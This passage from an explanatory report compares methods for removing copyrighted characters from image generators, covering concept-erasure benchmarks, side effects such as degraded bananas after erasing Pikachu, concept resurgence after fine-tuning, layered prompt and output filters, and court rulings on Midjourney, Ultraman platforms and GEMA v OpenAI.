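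| ESD | 4.7% | 36.0% |
| UCE | 3.4% | 9.6% |
| MACE | 5.0% | 9.0% |

The two unedited models have nearly the same rate, but the results for concept ablation and ESD are almost reversed. The tests used different detectors and characters, but each method's settings probably matter more. For example, one version of ESD trains about 44 million weights and another about 816 million, and the results of concept ablation depend on the replacement term.

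*Erase but Preserve* shows how much the replacement can matter. The second column gives results for general replacements, such as an empty text or "toy". Switching to a learned anchor for each character lowered recognition from 36.0% to 13.6% with ESD and from 6.0% to 3.2% with concept ablation, but raised it from 9.0% to 17.5% with MACE. A rights holder who is told only that a company "used ESD" therefore learns very little about how well the character was removed.

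*eval-unlearn* (2026) aims to make results comparable. It provides a shared program that runs different methods on one base model, and a public leaderboard that records all the settings. This should help an operator choose a method, but the operator still has to test the model it releases.

The low rates in the 10-character test are also less precise than the 10,000 prompts suggest. On a separate set of Disney pictures, the detector found 83.2% of the characters and wrongly reported one in 1.5% of the pictures without any. Correcting for these errors would lower UCE's rate from 3.4% to about 2.3% and raise the unedited model's from 68.3% to about 82%. The detector could also decline to identify a character when the resemblance was only partial, so a half-recognisable Mario may have counted as successfully removed.

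Moon and colleagues also translated 1,000 prompts per character into five European languages. The character still appeared in 1.4% of the pictures generated from these prompts after editing with UCE and 5.7% after editing with MACE, compared with 51% for the unedited model. These results are reassuring, but names such as Mario and Pikachu stay the same in all five languages, so this isn't a hard test.

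Very few tests leave out the character's name. Pham and colleagues ran one on Mario, using prompts that give enough context to produce him without naming him. Adding their contexts to AP lowered the resemblance to Mario compared with AP alone, which supports the idea that a model trained only on the bare name can still produce the character from other prompts. But the test covered one character on an old model, and it doesn't show how well UCE or MACE would do.

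No published test of this kind seems to exist for newer generators. *Minimalist Concept Erasure in Generative Models* (2025) erased characters including Batman, Superman and the Hulk from FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX, but its ordinary test prompts contained the erased concepts. Grebe and colleagues also named the characters in their prompts. An operator who erases Mario from a current model will have to test whether "videogame, plumber" still produces him.

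### Pikachu and the bananas

An edit that affects more than the character's name can also affect subjects that nobody wanted to remove. To measure this, Moon and colleagues used the image-text model CLIP to find the 100 dictionary words closest to each erased character, then generated ten pictures for each word.

Before any edit, the requested subject appeared in 57.8% of these pictures. The rate was 55.2% after concept ablation, 50.3% after UCE, 38.3% after MACE and 32.9% after ESD. However, concept ablation also left the characters in a third of the pictures whose prompts named them. UCE was better than MACE and ESD at both removing the characters and preserving similar subjects, at least when prompts named the characters.

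Some of the damage is easy to explain from the character's colours. After the researchers erased Pikachu, who is yellow, the models also had trouble with yellow fruit:

| Method used to erase Pikachu | Bananas (of 10) | Lemons (of 10) | Mickey Mouse (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| UCE | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Concept ablation | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| MACE | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| ESD | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With only ten pictures per word, a difference of one or two means little. But ESD's drop from 8 bananas to 2 is large, and MACE drew some of its bananas in the wrong colour. An operator choosing the permitted subjects for a Pikachu test would be unlikely to think of bananas. The list of nearest words is a good way to find such cases, and it takes almost no work to produce.

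EMMA found a similar pattern for everyday objects. The unedited model drew about 94% of requested objects, whether or not they resembled the one to be erased. After MACE, the rate was 91.6% for random objects and 79.4% for similar ones, such as a motorbike when the erased object was a bicycle. After UCE, the rates were 93.4% and 86.0%. MACE didn't lower the rate for similar logos noticeably more than for random ones, after accounting for the unedited model's lower starting rate on similar logos.

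EraseBench, a 2025 benchmark, also tests for damage to related subjects. According to Wei and colleagues, it covers objects, art styles and unsafe content but has no copyright category. Some of its prompts omit the erased name, but they use short synonyms, such as "physical combat" for "fight". It therefore can't show whether removing Mario damages Luigi, or whether a 60-word description gets the model to draw Mario again.

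### Characters that come back after fine-tuning

People who download an open-weight model often fine-tune it, for instance to draw their own dog. This can undo an erasure even if the training pictures are unrelated to the erased subject, an effect that *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) calls concept resurgence.

In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the edited models on four pictures of a dog, using three common methods: DreamBooth, LoRA and Custom Diffusion. The table shows the share of test prompts that produced a gun.

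| Erasure method | Before fine-tuning | DreamBooth | LoRA | Custom Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

All the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that each was measured on about 50 prompts. UCE's rise from 8% to 10% could then come from a single prompt, but ESD's rise from 2% to 24% is too large to be due to chance.

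Four pictures of a dog contain no information about what a gun looks like. If the edited model can draw guns again after training on them, it must have kept most of what it knew about how guns look, and ESD must mainly have cut the link between the word "gun" and that knowledge. The same could well be true of characters, but Li, Xiong and colleagues tested guns, nudity and Van Gogh's style, so their rates may not apply to Mario.

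SHACE, their partial fix, freezes some of the model's attention heads during the erasure, so that the edit has to go into other weights. Heads are units that work in parallel within an attention layer. To choose which ones to freeze, the researchers first fine-tune the original model on unrelated subjects and find the 30 heads whose output changes least. The idea is that later fine-tuning tends to bring these stable heads back towards their original behaviour, which would undo any edit stored there.

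Freezing heads clearly helped. With the same erasure but no frozen heads, guns went from 0% to 34% after DreamBooth. But freezing either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones left guns at 4% on the same test, compared with 6% for the carefully chosen heads. The chosen heads did better against deliberate attacks, so the selection may still matter, but the result on ordinary prompts doesn't support the explanation very well.

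Li, Xiong and colleagues also acknowledge that neither SHACE nor any other edit of this kind can guarantee in general that a subject stays erased if someone trains the model on pictures of it. A user with a few pictures of Mario can try to teach him to the model again. The result doesn't reveal much about the original edit, because the model can learn his appearance from the new pictures.

*Unstable Unlearning* found that the severity of resurgence rose sharply with the number of subjects ESD had erased together. An erased subject could also return in response to a prompt for something else. After fine-tuning, for example, a model drew an erased car when prompted for an aeroplane. ESD, UCE and MACE all had this problem in at least one of two tests, one with three erased objects and the other with five, while three other methods appeared to avoid it.

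Before releasing a model from which a whole catalogue of characters has been erased, an operator should fine-tune a copy on a few unrelated pictures and rerun all the tests on it. The detector should check every picture for every erased character, including pictures generated from permitted prompts. Otherwise, the tester might count a picture of Mario as evidence that the model can still draw an ordinary plumber.

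### What tougher erasure costs

Deliberate attacks can also recover erased subjects from models that pass ordinary tests. Robust erasure tries to prevent this by searching during training for inputs that still produce the subject and erasing those too.

Robust methods do help, but their benefit for characters looks small so far. In the test by Moon and colleagues, the ten characters appeared in 2.6% of pictures with Receler, a robust method, compared with 3.4% with UCE. Under attack, the rates were 0.9% for Receler, 2.0% for UCE and 39.3% for the unedited model. UCE already resisted most of these attacks on characters, although it did almost nothing against the same kind of attack for unsafe content.

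Receler's small lead came with more damage to other subjects. Models edited with Receler drew the subjects closest to the erased characters in 37.1% of pictures, compared with 50.3% for UCE. After Receler erased Pikachu, the model drew a banana and a lemon only once each in ten attempts, and never drew Mickey Mouse. Receler also took about 100 minutes per character, while UCE took about six seconds.

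AdvUnlearn, another robust method, can damage ordinary pictures much more. In the nudity tests by Sakurai and colleagues, its FID on everyday scenes (lower is better) was 44.56, compared with 12.92 for the high setting of T2S2, which leaves the model's weights unchanged.

Robust erasure can do less damage to a model's ability to draw other objects. When Pham and colleagues used AdvUnlearn to erase five objects at once, the model could draw only 46% of other objects recognisably, about the same as with standard ESD. Adding paired contexts to AdvUnlearn raised this to 73%, and the erased objects still stayed out of 99% of pictures.

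These figures are promising, but they come from tests with objects on an older model. Grebe and colleagues warn that robust methods don't transfer easily to newer transformer-based generators. It also isn't clear that these methods would help with ordinary descriptions of a character. They might, since both attacks and descriptions reach the character without the usual name, but an input a training program finds by searching may look nothing like what a person would type.

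### Could a model draw a character it never saw?

Even a perfect edit would arguably leave the model able to draw Mario from a description, because a model that had never seen him could still assemble him from a full enough list of his features.

The argument correctly shows that a company can't guarantee its model will never draw a character, even after removing everything the model had learned about that character. But it doesn't show how often this would happen, which depends on how much of the character can be described in words and how closely the model follows that description.

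The logo results suggest that a description can often fail to make a model draw the thing described. People could identify every logo they were tested on from its description, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the right logo from only 16–20% of descriptions, even though it had seen many of these logos in training. It did even worse with celebrities, because a sentence can't describe a face precisely enough. A cartoon character with a simple costume is probably much easier to draw from a description. Newer models also tend to follow long prompts more closely, so the argument should become stronger as generators improve.

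An edited model that draws Mario only when given a full description of him may have lost the character and simply be following the description. That explanation hardly applies to short prompts such as "videogame, plumber", which don't describe his appearance. If the model draws Mario from those two words, the edit has failed. Testers should therefore report results for short prompts separately from those for full descriptions.

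Besides removing what the model learned, an operator could train it to draw something else whenever a prompt combines a red cap, a moustache and blue overalls, much as concept ablation does with a name. This might work, but the edit would behave like a filter inside the weights. It would cover only descriptions similar to those used in training, and it would sometimes change the picture for a user who wanted an ordinary plumber with a moustache. Trying to remove the individual features instead would be worse, as the missing bananas show.

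An operator can estimate how much of a character comes from the user's words by inventing a few new mascots that the model can't have seen. The mascots should be about as complicated as Mario. The tester describes each one in 60 words, generates pictures, and asks people with a drawing of the mascot in front of them whether they recognise it. That gives a baseline for what the model can do with words alone:

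learned look remaining = (rate after edit − baseline) / (rate before edit − baseline)

Suppose people recognise the mascots in 12% of pictures, and recognise Mario in 40% before the edit and 14% after it. The result is (14 − 12) / (40 − 12), or about 7%, so the edit has removed nearly everything it could be expected to remove. If people still recognise Mario in 30% of pictures after the edit, the result is about 64%, and most of his look is probably still in the weights.

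This is only an estimate, because people know Mario so well that they may recognise him from a cap and a moustache, while an unfamiliar mascot needs a closer match. The baseline would then be too low, and the edit would look worse than it is. Using several mascots and asking about specific features, such as cap colour and moustache shape, should reduce the problem.

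## Choosing controls for a hosted service, a released model or a court order

The right control depends mostly on who runs the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can add checks and correct them daily. A company that publishes its weights can't take them back, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. A platform that hosts users' add-on models also has to deal with files uploaded to restore a removed character.

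### Hosted services

A hosted service should normally start with controls around the model, because the operator can change them quickly and they can't damage the weights.

| Control | Time to add a character | Cost per picture | Permitted uses most at risk | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of names | Minutes | Under a millisecond | Ordinary words that are also names | Whether named prompts fail |
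| Language model that reads the prompt | Minutes | Tenths of a second to several seconds | Generic plumbers and superheroes | Whether prompts fail, but not why |
| Rewriting with a negative prompt | Minutes | One call to a language model | Details the user asked for | Very little |
| Output filter | Minutes with reference pictures, longer if it needs training | A fraction of a second, plus the wasted picture if it withholds one | Lookalikes, parody and fan art | Very little |
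| Weight edit | Seconds to hours, plus testing | None | Similar characters and objects | How the model behaves, if the weights are public |
| Retraining on cleaned data | A new training run | None | Whatever the cleaning removed by mistake | How the model behaves, if the weights are public |

It makes sense to run the checks that need the least compute first. The list of names can block obvious requests, a language model can screen the remaining prompts, and the output filter can check every generated image. Prompt rewriting and negative prompts are most useful when someone asks for a plumber and would accept one who isn't Mario.

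Editing the weights of a hosted model is harder to justify. Every customer gets the edit's side effects, such as badly drawn bananas, and the operator has to repeat the edit for each new version of the model. It may still be worthwhile for a few characters that the service must never draw, because an edit keeps working when someone misconfigures a filter. Microsoft's Copilot once showed pictures of Mickey Mouse below a message refusing to draw him. An edited model would probably not have produced those pictures.

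Licences are another reason to leave a hosted model's weights alone. Suppose a studio lets only one toy company generate Elsa. A filter can make an exception for that company's account, but the weights are the same for every customer. An operator who has already erased Elsa could train a small add-on that restores her and load it only for the toy company. This takes more work than a filter exception, but a mistake in the filter wouldn't let other customers generate her.

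### What gets past two checks

Suppose that 30% of described prompts would produce a protected character if the service had no controls. A prompt check stops 8% of those prompts, and an output check catches 86% of the pictures that remain. These rates are illustrative, though they are close to some of the measured averages. The share of described prompts that still deliver the character is:

0.30 × (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.86) ≈ 0.039

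Out of 1,000 described prompts, 300 would produce a picture of the character. The prompt check stops 24 of these and the output check catches about 237 more, which leaves 39. Nearly all of the reduction comes from the output check, which would let 42 pictures through on its own, compared with 276 for the prompt check alone.

Multiplying the rates assumes that the two checks fail independently, but often they don't. A minor character from an old cartoon may be missing from the list of names and go unrecognized by both the language model that checks the prompt and the vision-language model that checks the picture. If the operator's written policy omits company mascots, both checks will let them through.

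With such a weak prompt check, the overlap can have little effect. Even if the output check would have caught all 24 stopped requests anyway, the total is 4.2%. Overlap matters more when both checks look strong. If the prompt check stopped 90% of requests, multiplication would give 0.4%. But if the output check missed every character that the prompt check missed, the true figure would be 3%, about seven times as high.

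Individual characters can also differ widely from the average. Suppose half of the prompts describe famous characters, and the two checks stop 14% and 98% of them. The other half describe obscure characters, and the checks stop 2% and 74%. The averages are still 8% and 86%, but 0.5% of the prompts for famous characters succeed, compared with 7.6% for obscure ones. The owner of an obscure character would see about fifteen times as many prompts succeed as the owner of a famous one.

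People who are trying to produce a character will also get past the controls more often than the average user. Disney and Universal's 2025 complaint against Midjourney, *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement*, describes forums and marketplaces where users share tips for producing the studios' characters. If someone finds a wording that passes the prompt check and always produces the character, 14% of the pictures will get through, so a few attempts will often be enough. An operator should collect these shared prompts and add them to its tests.

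Each extra check also adds its own mistakes. If the prompt check wrongly refuses 3% of harmless requests and the output check withholds 2% of the harmless pictures that remain, users lose 4.9% of their harmless pictures.

To measure how much the checks overlap, an operator can take a random sample of the requests that the prompt check stopped, generate the pictures privately, and run the output check on them. People then label these pictures, along with a sample of those that both checks let through. This takes a few thousand pictures and gives a much better estimate than multiplying two rates from different tests.

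### Models that anyone can download

A publisher of open weights has to assume that users will delete the filters. It can clean the training data, erase characters before release, and publish only a version with that edit merged into the weights. It then has no further cost per picture. If a studio complains a month later, the publisher can release a new version but can't correct the old one, which will already be on thousands of computers.

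The publisher of a released model can't undo a bad edit overnight, as the operator of a hosted service can. Testing before release, including tests on a fine-tuned copy, is therefore much more important than it is for a hosted service. The publisher should also check the characters it didn't mean to remove.

Editing a released model's weights to remove a character is worthwhile even though users can retrain the model to restore it. Anyone who downloads an unedited model can produce Mario by typing two words, perhaps without meaning to. After the edit, they have to collect pictures of him and train the model on them, which takes effort and shows intent. A company with a licence for a character can restore it in the same way.

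A rights holder can gather much better evidence from a model with open weights. It can run thousands of prompts on its own machines, without the provider's limits or knowledge, and repeat the test with the same starting noise. With a hosted service, the rights holder can only count refusals and pictures, and the provider may change the system the next day.

### Platforms for add-on models

An add-on model is a small file that changes what a base generator draws. Most add-ons for characters use LoRA, which leaves each large matrix of weights W in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

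new W = W + BA

A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has 9 million weights. An add-on that changes it through the product of two smaller matrices, 3,000 by 16 and 16 by 3,000, has only 96,000, about 1% as many. A user can therefore train an add-on with little compute on a small set of pictures and share it as a file that others load in seconds.

Erasing Mario from the base model gives a platform little protection against uploaded add-on files that supply his appearance. A list of banned names doesn't help much either, because the uploader can call the file "red plumber" and train it to respond to a made-up word.

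A platform should test what each new add-on does. It can load the add-on, generate 20 pictures with the uploader's suggested words and 20 with plain prompts such as "a person standing", and run an output filter on all of them. At two seconds per picture on a fast generator, this adds 80 seconds per upload. An uploader can still hide the word that triggers the character, so a platform that also generates pictures for users should keep checking those pictures. A platform that trains the add-ons itself can check the training pictures too. Checksums only block exact copies of a banned file, because saving the file again at a different precision changes the checksum.

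Chinese courts have dealt with such a platform in a case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. Users had shared LoRA add-ons they had trained on pictures of him. The Hangzhou Internet Court held the platform liable for helping its users infringe and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan, about $4,000. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in December 2024. Although the platform hadn't made the pictures itself, it should have noticed what users were sharing because Ultraman is so well known.

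An American platform might have a better defence, because in March 2026 the US Supreme Court limited secondary liability (liability for other people's infringement) in a case between the internet provider Cox and Sony Music. But Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes a later case in which NVIDIA compared its AI development toolkit to Cox's general-purpose internet service. The court let the contributory infringement claim proceed because the toolkit allegedly included scripts for downloading a data set that contained the plaintiffs' books. By the same reasoning, a general upload button is probably safer than a feature built for sharing famous characters.

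### What courts have said about filters

The clearest order on filtering comes from another Ultraman case. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled against a company whose website drew Ultraman on request, using another provider's model. The company had started blocking keywords, but other words connected with Ultraman still produced him. The court ordered the company to take further measures, such as keyword filtering, until normal use of Ultraman-related prompts no longer produced substantially similar pictures. It also awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company hadn't trained the model.

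The Guangzhou order requires a result and leaves the method mostly open. It doesn't settle how much the company has to do about prompts that describe a character without naming him. Typing the name of an Ultraman series is clearly normal use of the service, but spending an hour describing a silver giant may not be.

No US court has yet decided whether Midjourney must filter characters. In their complaint, Disney and Universal say two measures are readily available: rejecting prompts for their characters and screening pictures before subscribers see them. They argue that Midjourney already blocks nudity and violence, and that other services already have copyright measures. They also argue that Midjourney could have left their works out of its training data.

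The plaintiffs asked the court to stop Midjourney from offering its service "without appropriate copyright protection measures", but didn't define "appropriate". They didn't expressly ask for the model's weights to be edited or deleted. The Georgetown Law Tech Institute predicted that such an order would force at least a temporary shutdown. The length of the shutdown would depend on what the court counted as appropriate. Midjourney could block a list of character names within a day, but no published control would let it guarantee that prompts describing a character without naming it never produce that character.

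In its answer, Midjourney (2025) admitted that it can moderate prompts and that it had no measures specific to the studios' works, but denied that it needed any. It argued that it can't know whether a picture infringes without notice from the owner and information about how the picture is used. People may have lawful reasons to draw a famous character, such as non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas, or social commentary. Midjourney's terms forbid infringement, and it said the studios should have submitted the addresses of specific pictures through its takedown procedure.

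The measurements support part of each side's argument. The studios are right that a service can refuse most prompts that name a character, since several competitors do. Their claim that Midjourney could "easily" stop the problem is too strong, because users can describe characters instead of naming them. Midjourney is right that a filter can't detect whether a picture will end up in a parody or on a T-shirt. But a takedown procedure removes only the pictures the owner has found, and another user can generate the same character again.

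There is also a dispute about when to judge a picture. In Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the lawyer Randall McCarthy points out that users may alter a picture before using it, so the first version may not be the finished product. The studios answer that Midjourney has already copied and distributed the character by the time the subscriber receives the picture.

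In July 2026 Midjourney asked the court to reject the contributory infringement claim, citing the Cox ruling. The studios replied that the ruling still allows claims against companies that intentionally promote infringement, according to Law360. Midjourney responded that the studios had shown no "clear" and "affirmative" encouragement (MLex, *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims*, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026). Even if Midjourney wins the motion, the studios' direct infringement claim will remain.

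Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California refused in May to dismiss the same studios' direct and secondary infringement claims against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. The ruling means the claims are plausible, but the studios still have to prove them.

Filters have already helped some developers in court. Taylor Wessing's *AI & Copyright Case Tracker* notes that Getty Images dropped its claim in London about Stable Diffusion's pictures partly because Stability AI agreed to block certain prompts. Ashurst contrasts the Midjourney case with an American case about Claude, in which the operator had measures against infringing outputs and the court found the training to be fair use.

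### Whether the weights are a copy

If the weights themselves count as a copy, a company could infringe copyright even if its filters block every infringing picture. Two European courts reached different results on this question in November 2025.

The Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case over song lyrics brought by GEMA, a German music collecting society. ChatGPT had produced the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025) and that it didn't matter how the memorisation worked in detail. It also found that a copy could exist even if someone needed further steps to make it visible.

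The court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis. According to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court reasoned that keeping the lyrics in the trained model did not serve any continuing analysis. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* reports that the order forbids OpenAI to reproduce the lyrics or store them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter on ChatGPT's answers would address the reproduction in those answers but not the storage.

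Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the court accepted that removing data from a trained model is difficult, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The firm suggests combining output limits and filters with licences or retraining for future versions.

The High Court in London rejected Getty's claim that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported into the UK. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under the relevant law. But an infringing copy has to contain a copy, and Getty accepted that the model had never stored its pictures. Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* quotes the judge's view that exposing weights to infringing copies during training isn't enough to make the model an infringing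 copy.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Munich court found that the models had memorised particular lyrics, while the London court relied on the parties' agreement that the model contained no copies. The London claim also concerned importing a model that Stability had trained elsewhere. Getty had withdrawn its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in the UK, so the court never ruled on that claim.

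Appeals against both rulings were pending in mid-2026, according to Taylor Wessing's tracker. Getty argues that an "infringing copy" doesn't have to contain an actual copy. Tobitt (2025) reports that the judge who let Getty's appeal proceed saw "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software.

If Getty wins, publishing weights could be riskier than hosting them. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that the weights enter the UK only when someone downloads the model. The web version would presumably escape liability because its weights stay on servers abroad. OpenAI could similarly try to comply with the German storage order by keeping its models outside Germany, but it still couldn't legally deliver the lyrics to users there.

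It is unclear how either approach applies to a character. Song lyrics are a fixed sequence of words, so a court can compare a model's output with them line by line. A generator that draws Mario under a parasol may not reproduce any particular training picture. Developers can argue that the model has learned what Mario looks like without storing a copy. Midjourney says its model synthesises each picture from scratch instead of retrieving one. Rights holders can reply that the character is protected, and that a model that reliably draws him must contain his appearance in some form.

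A Munich case that was pending in mid-2026 may test this. Penguin Random House is suing OpenAI over the children's book series "Little Dragon Coconut". According to Taylor Wessing's tracker, the publisher claims that ChatGPT produces pictures resembling the dragon and recognisable text from the books, and that these outputs show the model has memorised the works.

If courts extend the Munich reasoning to characters, the difference between a filter and a weight edit will matter even for a hosted service. A company that has erased the dragon could argue that its weights no longer contain him. The publisher could respond by showing that some description still produces him, or that he returns after the model is trained on unrelated pictures, as erased guns did after training on four pictures of a dog. No court appears to have considered such evidence yet.

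### Proving that an order works

Courts can obtain evidence that ordinary outsiders can't. Under an order of 29 September 2026, Midjourney must copy all the training data for versions 4 to 8 of its image model, and for its video model, into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. PayAuthors reports that the data includes captions and other records, and that a named person must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing. The studios can question that person. A sworn declaration is much stronger evidence than a company's blog post about clean data, though the record could still be false.

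Evidence about how easily a service produces characters has been harder to get. In June 2026 the court refused to make the studios hand over the prompts they had tried on Midjourney but left out of their complaint. *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), a post on Rebecca Tushnet's law blog, criticises the ruling for making it harder to ask how much effort an infringing picture took. If the studios needed 200 attempts to get one picture of Yoda, that would be evidence of how well the controls work.

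The court considered the unused prompts negligible beside the tens of millions of subscriber prompts associated with the studios' works. The parties plan to draw a statistical sample from those subscriber prompts, which is a better way to measure what users actually receive than using prompts written by lawyers or researchers. If experts examined 2,000 randomly chosen pictures and found a protected character in 20%, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. But a sample from before a new filter can't show how well that filter works, so the experts would need a second sample taken afterwards.

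For compliance to be checkable, a court order should list the characters and the protected versions of each, and set separate maximum occurrence rates for prompts that name a character and prompts that only describe one. It should also limit wrongful refusals, because otherwise the company could comply by refusing every request for a cartoon mouse. The company should log which control stopped each request, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the model or a filter. If the order requires the company to remove a character from the weights, experts need to test the model with all filters switched off.
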